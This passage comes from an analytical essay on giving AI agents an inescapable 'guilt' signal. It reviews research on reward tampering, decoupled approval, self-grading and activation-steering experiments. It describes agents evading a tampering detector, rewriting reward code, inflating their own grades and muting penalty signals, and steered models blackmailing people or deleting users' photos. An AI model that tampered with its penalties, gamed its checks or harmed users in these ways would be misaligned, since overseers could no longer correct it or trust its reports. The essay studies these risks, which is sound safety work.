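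Dienstbier's work with children is smaller but experimental. An experimenter asked each child to watch an old electric toy car and keep it from crashing. When the child's attention wandered, a hidden observer made it crash. The experimenter then told some children that they might feel bad because of what they had done, and told others that they might feel bad because the experimenter knew about it. Each child then watched a new car, believing that nobody could find out how well they did. Among 12 twins, those who heard the first explanation neglected the car for 177 seconds out of 12 minutes, while their co-twins neglected it for 322 seconds. In a study of 24 other children, those who heard the first explanation neglected the car for 80 seconds and the others for 187, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

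Both groups of children had the same bad feeling to remember, and the experimenter matched the two messages for emotional intensity. The explanation of the feeling differed, and the children who connected it to their own conduct behaved better when they thought nobody would know. This suggests that a designer should tie an agent's guilt to the breach rather than to a customer's complaint.

### Where the comparison with machines is weak

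People make excuses partly for an audience. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. When the stranger would not learn the total, 7.6 per cent of people with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which looks like an even split of the smaller sum. Only 2.6 per cent did so when the stranger would learn it. The people who gave €500 when the total was hidden knew how much they had kept, so they were trying to influence what the stranger believed. An artificial agent has this motive only if its training or its task makes other people's approval useful to it. An agent without the motive may rationalise less than people do.

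People also need excuses because they can't easily switch their guilt off. Brand's patients could switch their warning system off, and they did. An agent that can easily mute its signal, and doesn't mind doing so, has little reason to make excuses.

The greatest difference between a person and an artificial agent may be in what decides that a norm applies. In a person, the same mind wants the gain and judges the act. An engineer can separate these roles, as in Neufeld's norm-guided agent, where a separate component counts violations. The count would be the same even if the agent could construct a clever argument for eating a ghost.

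The division also matters during training. Suppose the agent's own verdict determines its guilt. It earns 0 if it judges that the norm applies and obeys, but 10 with no guilt if it judges that the norm doesn't apply and makes the sale. Training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to the permissive verdict. Africa and Ting's models learned to grade themselves generously in much the same way. If a separate judge correctly finds a breach, the same sale earns 10 − 15 = −5, and training weakens the permissive reasoning.

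No list of norms is complete, so an engineer may want a judge that can interpret them, perhaps another language model. Such a judge needs an explanation of why the agent acted as it did. If that explanation comes from the agent, an agent that can't change the verdict directly may still be able to change it by persuading the judge.

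## The view that the signal must be kept out of the agent's reach

A separate judge helps because the agent can't write the verdict itself. A designer could also put the rest of the guilt signal out of the agent's reach. Whether the agent wants to turn off its guilt would then matter little, because it would have no means of doing so.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, observe that tampering depends on both an agent's capability to tamper and its incentives. The dispute over whether an agent would mute its guilt or protect it is mostly about incentives, which are hard to observe. Capability is easier to check, because an engineer can look up which files a program is able to write to.

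### Pain that cannot be dismissed

Bodily pain is the obvious model for an involuntary signal. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern asks why pain has to hurt when a painless warning could carry the same information. He compares such a warning to a computer pop-up, which people read and close. He answers that people would dismiss the warning too often, as Brand's patients did when they switched off their warning system.

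Gwern's theory involves two levels of learning. In a company, managers can plan quickly using forecasts and internal targets, but the forecasts may be wrong. Bankruptcy is a slow, crude check on those forecasts, and none of them can cancel it. In a person, planning is the fast level and pain is the check, which Gwern calls an "outer loss". Pain ties a person's plans to the condition of their skin, muscles and joints, and it counts against a plan whether or not the person thinks it is relevant.

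He contrasts this with an imaginary mind that enjoys running across burning sand because it plans to reach water on the other side. If there is no water, nothing corrects the mistake, and the mind could go on enjoying the run until it was crippled.

People have to take pain into account when they decide what to do, but they will accept it for a good enough reason. They put up with a vaccination needle, and a few have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. An involuntary guilt signal that worked this way would still let an agent break a norm when the gain was large enough, whereas Neufeld's separate violation count removes that option.

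Gwern thinks people need pain because they plan badly, and he says a superintelligent AI able to foresee every injury might not need it. This reasoning applies less well to guilt, because an agent usually has a reason to avoid injury to itself but can foresee an injury to a customer perfectly and still not care.

### Feeling pain without minding it

Some people are born without the pain signal. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. When she was four, she broke a bone in her foot. She showed no pain, so doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks. By the age of five, she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. Reasoning can evidently replace pain for a danger that somebody has already noticed, but it didn't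 help with the broken foot. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, the injuries that build up in such children contribute to their shorter lives.

In pain asymbolia, people detect pain but it doesn't bother them. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* traces the condition to a patient Schilder and Stengel described in 1928. She could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body but was indifferent to painful stimuli and injured herself. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases since. Six of them were stroke patients who, according to *Pain suffering and the self*, didn't pull away from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

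The cause is uncertain. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, links some cases to damage in the insula, a region deep in the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the six patients' injuries often spread into neighbouring regions and that nobody had replicated the finding.

Morphine can have a similar effect on ordinary patients. Gwern quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1978 that people given morphine after a pain has begun commonly report that the pain is as intense as ever, but that they no longer mind it. Lobotomy patients said much the same.

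Animal experiments support the distinction without relying on self-report. *Modulation of the Negative Affective Dimension of Pain* describes a study in which a low dose of morphine didn't change how hard experimenters had to press before animals with nerve damage withdrew a paw, but the animals made less effort to escape or avoid the place where the pain occurred. The separation isn't complete, since *Morphine modulation of pain processing in medial and lateral pain pathways* found that morphine also weakened activity in the pathway that carries the sensation itself. But it cites a study of rats in which dulling the sensation took about 30 times the dose that reduced avoidance.

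This means that locking an agent's guilt reading isn't enough. Suppose a sales agent can't alter the reading but can alter how much it counts in the agent's choices. The agent cheats a customer for a gain of 10, and the reading rises to 15 as it should, but the agent gives the reading no weight and keeps the gain. An auditor who looked only at the reading would conclude that the signal was working. The auditor would also have to check, as the animal experimenters did, whether the agent gives anything up to avoid a high reading.

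Gwern's table of types of pain lists the morphine case as useful, presumably because the patient usually has a doctor looking after the injury. But if an agent no longer minds its guilt, there may be nobody looking after its customers.

### How hard muting has to be

In the worked example, muting the guilt subtracted only 3 from the agent's total, so harsher guilt made no difference. The designer would do better to make muting harder. Once muting subtracts at least 10, which is the gain from breaking the norm, guilt of 15 is enough to deter the agent.

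The guilt must also be at least as large as the temptation. If the agent can't mute the guilt but the guilt is only 6, it will break the norm for a temptation worth 10, because it still gains 4. For a temptation worth 50, both the guilt and the loss from muting must be at least 50.

The agent may also obey the norm when muting is possible but unreliable. Suppose an attempt still subtracts 3 but sometimes fails and leaves the full guilt of 15 in place. The agent obeys if attempts fail at least 47 per cent of the time.

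Hiding the guilt variable in an obscure file makes muting harder, but the protection weakens as the agent becomes a better programmer. Skill at searching files won't help the agent if the variable is on a machine it has no connection to. Arkin's military robot has no action that resets its guilt, but this protects the guilt only as long as nobody gives the robot a more general set of actions.

Uesato and colleagues doubt that engineers can always keep a sufficiently general agent away from its reward process. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that would gain nothing by tampering with the signal, even if they could reach it.

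### Ruling out actions that corrupt the evidence

One of these designs is Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, in which the agent may not take actions that would make its predicted readings differ from its beliefs about value.

In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad (worth −1) and a one-third chance that it is good (worth 1). A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. Without the restriction, the agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. It would treat that report as proof that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1. With the restriction, the agent must value a loss by its current beliefs, at −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

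They also ran a small simulation in which the sensor could work normally, reverse every reward, or stick at the lowest or highest value. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose to make it stick at the highest value. Under most settings, the restriction left the other agent only the actions that kept the sensor working.

The method requires some situations in which the designer is certain that the sensor is sound, so that the agent's beliefs can start out consistent. Two well-chosen situations were enough in the simulation, but the agent there had only ten possible goals to consider, and a realistic agent would have far more.

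The restriction also compares one set of the agent's beliefs with another, so it fails if both are wrong in the same way. Suppose a sales agent has become certain that a misleading tactic is innocent. It expects no guilt whether the sensor is working or disconnected, so the predictions match and the restriction allows it to disconnect the sensor. Everitt and Hutter accept that an agent could tamper inadvertently, but they expect this to be rare because the agent would have no incentive to do it. Even so, an agent that had reasoned its way to a convenient verdict could still disconnect the sensor, the one thing that might have corrected it.

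Somebody else could tamper with the sensor too, and Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the agent would accept correction.

### Approval for an action the agent isn't taking

Uesato and colleagues begin with a supervisor who scores actions by how much she approves of them, considering their long-term consequences. In their method, "decoupled approval", the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then uses her score to make only the action she was asked about more or less likely.

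Suppose the supervisor scores an honest sale at 5 and muting the guilt signal at −5, but muting adds 20 to the next score. An agent that learns from scores for its own actions gets 5 for honesty and −5 + 20 = 15 for muting, so it learns to mute. Now suppose the agent learns from scores for the actions it asks about, and chooses its questions independently of what it does. If it mutes on half of its steps, muting adds an average of 10 to the score for each question. Questions about honest sales then average 15 and questions about muting average 5, so honest sales still score 10 higher.

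The proof follows the same reasoning. Write *δ*(*k*) for the true approval of the action *k* in the question, *c* for the amount that tampering adds, and *D*(*k*) for the change to the policy that makes *k* more likely. Before scaling by the learning rate, the average update is:

E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) × *D*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) × *D*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[*D*(*k*)]

The average of *D*(*k*) over the policy's own choices is always zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The last term is therefore zero, so tampering does not change the average direction of learning.

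Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks in the room, which it can push. The table gives results for several agents, including one trained on true rewards it could not alter.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
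|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval was as effective at preventing tampering as putting the rewards out of reach. Agents still tampered in 6 per cent of episodes, but this may have been accidental, since an agent looking for apples can bump into the blocks. Agents trained with a second version of the method, built on a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12 per cent of episodes, compared with 26 per cent without decoupling.

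A penalty for detected tampering resembles a guilt signal that treats muting as a breach. Uesato and colleagues first trained a neural network to recognise tampering. It detected every episode of tampering by an agent that had been trained without the detector. They then trained a new agent with the detector in place. That agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

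The table does not show that decoupled approval depends on an accurate supervisor. The simulated supervisor was a network trained on true rewards, so the experimenters first needed a set of rewards that no agent could tamper with. With a human supervisor, the method assumes that her approval is accurate, including for actions she never sees carried out.

The proof also assumes that tampering raises every score equally. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption too strong for many real settings because of "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only for questions about those same actions. An agent might persuade the supervisor that muting is harmless. If muting adds 20 only to the scores for questions about muting, and the agent mutes on half of its steps, those scores average −5 + 10 = 5, the same as honesty. If it mutes more often, training favours muting. If it mutes on one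 step in ten, the average is −3 and training favours honesty. The method would then protect an agent that already rarely tampers, which is close to what Uesato and colleagues suspect.

### Rewards that read thoughts

A supervisor who scores actions can't tell a salesman who believes the false claim he repeats from one who knows it is false, though only the second would feel guilty. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks the human drives behind morality, norm-following and self-image work differently, because the brain's reward system also takes in a crude reading of what the person is thinking.

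Byrnes argues that a behaviourist reward gradually weakens the link between an agent's behaviour and its motives. Suppose an agent is rewarded for making claims it believes. Eventually it makes a claim it is only 95 per cent sure of, then one at 90 per cent, and gets the same reward each time. Training ends up favouring such claims whether or not the agent believes them. A reward that also depended on the agent's confidence could stop this drift.

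A guilt signal of this kind would respond to the agent's own estimate of the chance that it was about to mislead a customer. An agent that privately put the chance at 80 per cent couldn't escape the guilt by writing an argument for 60, provided the reading of its thoughts picked up the private estimate. Wilful ignorance would be harder to catch. An agent that had never opened the fault reports might sincerely believe that the product was safe, and even an accurate reading would show nothing wrong.

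Byrnes has serious doubts about copying these drives into machines. One of these is "Approval Reward", which he connects with norm enforcement and status-seeking. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment is hard” discourse seems alien*, he says he has "strong concerns" that it won't work in artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), though he has no airtight proof that it won't. He also thinks his pessimistic argument about behaviourist rewards applies to at least some rewards based on reading an agent's thoughts. An agent might learn to manipulate this signal too, and training against it could change the reading without changing the agent's conduct.

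### When the locked signal is wrong

If a locked signal is badly set, the agent it harms can't fix it. Gwern acknowledges that pain backfires in this way. Chronic pain can persist when it no longer warns of anything useful, and the patient can't dismiss it. Similarly, a sales agent might feel guilt of 15 every time it declined an unjustified refund. It would start granting all such refunds, even if it clearly understood that the guilt was mistaken.

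The designer can answer this by locking out the agent but not its maintainers. Someone with chronic pain can't turn it off but can go to a doctor. Similarly, the agent could report that its guilt seemed wrong, and a maintainer could examine the case and adjust the signal. This reopens a route to tampering, because an agent that wants less guilt has a reason to complain even when the guilt is warranted. Complaining is slower and more visible than editing a file, but the safeguard depends on maintainers who can tell a fair complaint from a self-serving one.

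Guilt that the agent can't escape may also paralyse it. In *NormGym*, agents that faced penalties they couldn't alter spent much of their time standing still. An agent has a reason to stand still if acting risks guilt and waiting doesn't, and the designer could deal with that by counting harmful inaction as a breach. A constant penalty alone wouldn't paralyse an agent with a fixed lifetime, because subtracting 15 from every option leaves their order unchanged. But if the agent can shut itself down, constant guilt gives it a reason to do so, because shutting down would end the guilt.

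Another remedy is to let the agent work off some of its guilt by repairing the harm, but only a small part. Suppose cheating a customer gains the agent 10 and causes 15 of guilt. If an apology removed all the guilt, the agent could cheat, apologise, and keep the 10. Cheating becomes worthwhile once the apology removes more than 5. Gwern quotes an extreme version of the problem from lecture notes by Lenhart Schubert, in which an agent rewarded for repairing its injuries would injure itself to collect the reward.

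### What a lock leaves open to argument

Locking the signal does not protect the judgement that triggers it. In the worked example, an agent facing guilt of 15 breaks the norm once it is less than two-thirds sure that the norm applies, even if muting is impossible. A perfect lock could make this more common, because an agent that would otherwise have muted its guilt could then reduce the guilt of breaking the norm only by finding reasons to doubt that the norm applies.

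Pain largely avoids the problem because it responds to heat and pressure, which nobody can argue away. A designer could try to give guilt a similarly crude trigger, such as the number of customers who return a product. The agent couldn't dispute the number, but it might lower it by making returns difficult. It would also feel guilty about honest sales that customers regretted. A trigger that recognised fair exceptions would again require judgement.

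The designer can have someone other than the agent judge whether an action breaks the norm, as decoupled approval does. The supervisor must then understand the proposed action well enough to score it accurately. If she relies on the agent's description, the agent can win her sincere approval by leaving out the fault in the product. Keeping the signal out of reach therefore works best for norms that a supervisor can check independently, such as a spending limit. It is less effective for norms like honesty, where the agent may know more about the case than anyone who judges it.

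### If the guilt matters morally

If being penalised were bad for the agent, an inescapable penalty would be worse than an escapable one. Gwern quotes *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), in which Brian Tomasik suggests that concern for artificial agents could favour training them with rewards instead of punishments. But Tomasik notes that adding a large constant to every reward would make them all positive without changing the agent's behaviour, and that it seems absurd for suffering to depend on a minus sign. He finds it more plausible that a negative experience is one the agent tries to escape and to have less of in future, though he admits that seeking and avoiding can be hard to tell apart. By that standard, guilt that works as intended is a negative experience, and keeping the signal out of the agent's reach removes one way to escape it.

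On the other hand, locking the signal lets the designer set the guilt no higher than the gain from a breach, and an agent that obeys avoids even that. Most of the remaining guilt would come from false alarms and unavoidable breaches. Guilt does the least good in those cases, so a maintainer would have reason to turn the signal down even if the agent's welfare didn't matter.

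## Do language models remove a bad internal state when they can?

Tomasik counts an experience as negative if the agent tries to escape it. This suggests a fairly direct experiment, in which researchers put a language model into a bad internal state, offer it a way out and see whether the model takes it. A state's valence is how good or bad it is for the one in it, and researchers often identify valence in animals by whether the animal works to keep the state or escape it. An agent that never acted to escape a bad state would have little motive to suppress its guilt.

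### Pain that exists only in the prompt

In an early experiment with imaginary pain, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and told them they would receive that many points. They told the models that the goal was to get the most points, but that picking 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, ranked from 1 to 10. Each model played 50 times at each pain level. Without the threat of pain, all nine picked 3 every time.

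On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the extra point when the pain was mild and gave it up once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. But when the prompt described the pain in words, Command R+ went back to maximising points once the pain was "excruciating".

Nothing happened to a model that picked 3. The models could have learned from human writing what a person would give up to avoid pain. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models represent in detail how strongly pain motivates behavior, but they don't present the game as a test of whether a model feels anything. A sales agent could similarly represent how much guilt deters people without feeling guilt itself.

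### A good zone and a bad zone

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, induced a state instead of describing one. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. To find a direction for valence, they gave each model 224 short passages about positive states such as relief and 224 about negative states such as dread, and recorded the activity in its middle layer. The direction is

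**v** = (I − UᵀU)(**h**₊ − **h**₋)

where **h**₊ and **h**₋ are the average activity for the positive and negative passages. U holds the ten strongest patterns of variation across 96 neutral passages, and the first bracket removes them. Adding **v** should put the model in a more positive state, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered it only during its visits to one of the zones. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

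An obvious explanation is that the model was responding to its own text. Under negative steering, OLMo-2-32B, a mid-sized model with public weights, wrote about crushing silence and menacing shadows, and a reader with no stake would also pick the other zone after reading that. When the model reprocessed the same text without steering, the text alone still affected its choice.

### The same words with a different history

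A language model stores intermediate results from earlier text in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for every new word. In a second version of the test, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then fed the finished text back through the model and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. The visible words were identical in every condition, and only the cache differed.

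They measured preference as the log probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name. In one session, positive steering raised this margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which increased the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. Across 160 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose with the dose, while random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, and it reversed when the question was which zone to avoid.

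The state doesn't seem to have belonged to the model in particular. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the text so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits (the ratios were between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models). The models they tested also expected a third person, who had never been to either zone, to share the preference. The models may have learned something about the zones, much as a traveller learns about a hotel from a friend who was miserable there.

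### Where the preference comes from

Berg and Kaiser compared published versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of its training to find when valence begins to affect choice. In the base model, which has learned only to predict text, the hidden state had almost no effect on choice. The effect was still small after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It rose close to its final size during direct preference optimisation, which pushes the model towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs. A last stage of reinforcement learning slightly reduced the effect.

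The valence direction hardly changed over these stages. The base model could already represent the difference between a good state and a bad one, but this had little influence on its choices. This is a little like pain asymbolia, in which people detect pain but don't mind it. Berg and Kaiser suggest that preference training teaches a model to associate positive states with preferred answers.

If that is right, a designer can't assume that a guilt signal will restrain a model just because the model represents it. Training has to make the signal influence the model's behavior, but the same training might also give the model a reason to remove the signal.

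### The reset tool

Berg and Kaiser tested removal only in OLMo-2-32B. They told the model it was in a "technical configuration session", and it answered two messages normally. The operator then announced an "adjustment" to its processing without explaining the effect, and the model wrote two replies under steering.

After clearing the adjustment, the operator gave the model three tools, which it was free to use or ignore. One applied the adjustment to the model's next reply at a strength the model chose, another cleared any adjustment from its next reply, and the third only recorded a note. In each of the next eight rounds, the operator asked how things were going. The first round had no adjustment. From the second round on, the adjustment returned unless the model had just overridden it with a tool.

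Berg and Kaiser ran 200 conversations in each condition and used 16 random directions as controls. The table shows how often the model called the reset tool in rounds when steering was active.

| Steering | Rounds in which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The model removed negative steering about five times as often as random steering, so a general tendency to undo any adjustment can't explain these rates. However, it didn't seek out the positive state. After full positive steering, it applied that steering to itself in the first round of 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 6.5 per cent for random directions and 10 per cent with no prior steering. The difference between 13.5 and 10 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

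OLMo-2-32B showed little sign of wireheading in the way Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would, by holding its reward at the maximum whenever it can. This is only mildly reassuring about guilt, because an agent can suppress guilt without pursuing any positive state.

Even with the steering at full strength, the model didn't clear the negative state in about two thirds of the rounds, although doing so took only a single line of text. In one conversation, it used the reset tool as soon as the steering returned, and wrote in the same reply that an AI has no personal experiences. The steering then lapsed for one reply and returned, and the model didn't remove it again.

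It is also unclear what the model was responding to. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this test, unlike the one with fixed text, doesn't separate the hidden state from the words. The model could read its own replies, so it may have reset itself because they had gone wrong. In another conversation it gave itself a half dose of positive steering, then cleared it and wrote that it was returning to its baseline to keep its assistance consistent. That sounds more like concern about the quality of its work than a wish to feel different.

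Berg and Kaiser also describe an experiment by Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, who gave two Qwen3 models tools for steering themselves towards states such as calm or focus. The models didn't ordinarily use the tools during tasks, but sometimes did when a simulated user kept rejecting their work. Here the trigger was an event in the conversation, which is closer to how guilt would arise.

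### Deleting a user's photographs for nothing

A related experiment on pain makes the evidence that models seek relief look weaker. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 models of widely varying sizes. They compared sentences about five kinds of pain with sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. One of the five kinds was moral injury, such as being forced to act against one's values. In every model, the resulting direction separated pain from the comparison sentences well. It also promoted words such as "shame", "guilt" and "worthless".

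They then measured the activity along this direction in 420 short conversations. It was above average when the user mistreated the model (+0.43 standard deviations) and below average when the user was suffering (−0.60). Accusing the model of a moral failure raised it to +0.48. A guilt signal based on this direction would therefore rise when the agent was accused and fall when a customer was in pain. An agent could keep the reading low by avoiding angry customers, whether or not it had harmed them. The directions for fear and negative emotion did respond to the user's suffering, so they might supply part of what this signal lacks.

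Tagliabue and colleagues based their behavioural test on research in which animals in pain choose painkillers. They steered three Qwen 2.5 models along the pain direction, offered them buttons, including one for relief, and made the alternatives more and more valuable. Some relief buttons ended the steering and others were fakes. If a model was pressing for relief, it should stop once a real button had worked and keep pressing a fake one. Before the test, the researchers had to train the models out of replying that an AI feels no pain, so the models may not behave quite like the public versions.

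Steered models chose buttons that deleted the user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return. Given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, the 32-billion-parameter model picked the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so steering hadn't simply broken it. Steering along random directions or a fear direction produced far fewer of these choices.

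If neither deletion brings relief, an agent looking for relief has no reason to prefer the harmful one. The title of an earlier version of the paper ended "act to relieve it", but Tagliabue and colleagues now think the steering mainly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm. The same doubt applies to Berg and Kaiser's reset tool, since negative steering might make a model more likely to call it for reasons unrelated to relief. A fake reset tool would help settle this. If the model kept calling the fake tool but stopped after using the real one, relief would be the better explanation.

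Under steering, the models called themselves failures, losers and bad people. That is closer to shame than to guilt, and in Tangney and colleagues' study of jail inmates only guilt was linked overall to less reoffending. The result also suggests that making breaches painful in this way might lead an agent to do more harm after its first breach. However, the steering was artificial and strong, so it doesn't show what a milder state arising from the model's own conduct would do.

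### What other emotional states do to conduct

The particular emotion may matter more than how unpleasant it is. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied 171 emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived a direction for each emotion from stories in which a character feels it. The main pattern of variation among these directions had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

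Steering the model towards "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way and to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. Steering it towards "loving" made it flatter users more. Steering it towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the change. On this evidence, a guilt signal might restrain an agent if it resembled sadness, but would make the agent dangerous if it resembled desperation.

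Andy Han and colleagues, whose work Williams also reviews, came closer to testing a learned penalty. They trained a small model in a maze where one kind of tile reduced its reward and another increased it. Training linked the penalised tiles to an internal direction that the model already had, on the negative side of Sofroniew and colleagues' pleasantness scale. When the researchers strengthened that direction during other tasks, the model interrupted sound reasoning with doubts, refused more requests and reported less confidence in its answers. Training can therefore link an ordinary penalty to a general internal sign that things are going badly. The model had no tool for removing that sign, so the experiment did not test whether it would.

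### Does the state motivate the model?

Williams argues that these findings don't yet show valence, even in the functional sense that leaves consciousness aside. He accepts that the models have internal states that vary in intensity and respond predictably to circumstances. But a preference, a judgement about value or a belief about somebody else's feelings could also have these properties. For example, a chess player can know that she is losing without feeling bad about it.

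According to Williams, valence is distinctive partly because of how it motivates. A pleasant state makes its subject want more of something, and an unpleasant one makes its subject want less. The resulting action may change the world, as when a person takes her hand off a hot pan, or only the state itself, as when she takes a painkiller for a headache. Suppressing guilt is an action of the second kind, and none of the three studies Williams examines tested for it.

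Richard Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, though the link was much weaker in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model might instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and end those conversations and rate them badly for that reason. Ending a conversation also changes the world, not just the model's state.

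He proposes a painkiller test with three unlabelled buttons. One would push the model's state in the positive direction, one in the negative direction, and one would do nothing. If the state has valence, the model should repeat the choices that improve it, and should do so more when it starts from a bad state. To stop the model from judging its state by negative text it has written, the experimenters would have it choose without writing anything first, or insert the same dummy text each time.

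In Berg and Kaiser's reset test, the model acted directly on its state, and did so more often when the state was worse. But it didn't pursue the positive state, and it could read its own replies. I think this is evidence for half of the motivational pattern, in one model.

Williams also asks whether the state is the model's own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion directions for itself, for the user and for fictional characters, and Maya's visits suggest the same. Tagliabue and colleagues found a difference between harm to the model and harm to the user, but they say the direction may track the pain of whoever is about to speak. The model may be playing a character, and a character in distress would plausibly use a reset tool.

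Removing the guilt signal would still do harm if the model were role-playing, because the signal would be gone either way. But role-play would change what we should predict, since whether the model removes its guilt should then depend on which character it is playing. The same model might leave the guilt alone when playing a conscientious clerk and clear it at once when playing a ruthless salesman.

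### From an unexplained adjustment to guilt

The state in the reset test wasn't tied to any norm or to anything the model had done, so removing it was most like the woman taking a painkiller for her headache. The operator never said what the adjustment was for, and gave the model permission to clear it. Even an agent that would defend a signal it endorsed would have had no reason to defend this one.

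In the worked example, the agent gave up 3 to mute its guilt and could then gain 10 by breaking the norm. In the reset test, the model gave up almost nothing to remove the bad state and gained only its removal. The experiment therefore shows that a bad state can sometimes be enough to make a model remove it when the model has almost nothing to lose by doing so. It doesn't show how much a model would give up to remove the state, or whether it would do so after being told not to.

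The timing also differed. The agent in the worked example muted its guilt before breaking the norm, whereas OLMo-2-32B only had to respond to a state it was already in. To disable a signal beforehand, a model would have to predict both the state and what it could gain by avoiding it.

In the two-zone test, a negative state made the models less inclined to return to whatever had come with it, which is how guilt about lying is supposed to discourage the next lie. In the reset test, one of these models also sometimes removed such a state. Neither test let a model choose between avoiding the state and removing it. If the bad zone also contained something the model would otherwise seek out, the model could either stay away or go in and use the reset tool. Going in and using the tool would be much closer to suppressing guilt.

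## What agents do when they can score or edit their own penalties

The reset tool gave OLMo-2-32B no benefit except the removal of a bad state. In other experiments, agents could get a better score by changing how their work was judged, because they either graded it themselves or could edit the code around the grading. None of these experiments involved guilt, but each gave the agent some control over a penalty.

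### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's two small models, which learned to grade themselves generously, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit sums, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In a control condition, the model did not grade itself and its reward was its measured accuracy. In an "honest" condition, it graded itself but the reward still depended only on accuracy. In a "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

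The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, the link accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 by which the models overrated their work. The rest may not all be overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how many words a summary shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly.

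On the sums and the film reviews, where the right answer was clear, the models barely overrated their work in the honest condition, and sometimes underrated it. When the grade was linked to the reward, they overrated their work on the reviews by about 0.20. Separating the two therefore removed nearly all the inflation on the clear tasks, but only part of it on summarising, which was more ambiguous. Compliance with a norm like "do not mislead customers" is harder to grade than a sum, and more like a summary, so a sales agent that reported its own guilt could easily report too little.

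Self-grading also affected the work. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries scored about 0.20 when the reward came from outside and about 0.05 when the model set its own. Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of its sums right. A model can evidently inflate its grades and still do the task, so good work doesn't show that a self-reported guilt reading is accurate.

A designer could copy the honest condition by letting the agent report its guilt without counting the report in its reward, but then something else must supply the penalty. Africa and Ting had a separate measure of accuracy, and a designer with an equally good measure of wrongdoing would have little need for the agent's own report. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because it expects them to influence whether people use it.

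### Rewriting the reward function

In 2024, Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested whether language models that had learned milder forms of dishonesty would go on to rewrite their own reward functions. The researchers first trained the models on tasks that rewarded flattery, then on tasks that rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The last task, used only for testing, gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward.

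Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the models rewrote that code in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, nor did training them to be harmless. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as only "weakly plausible", partly because ordinary training may never present a model with such a sequence of tasks.

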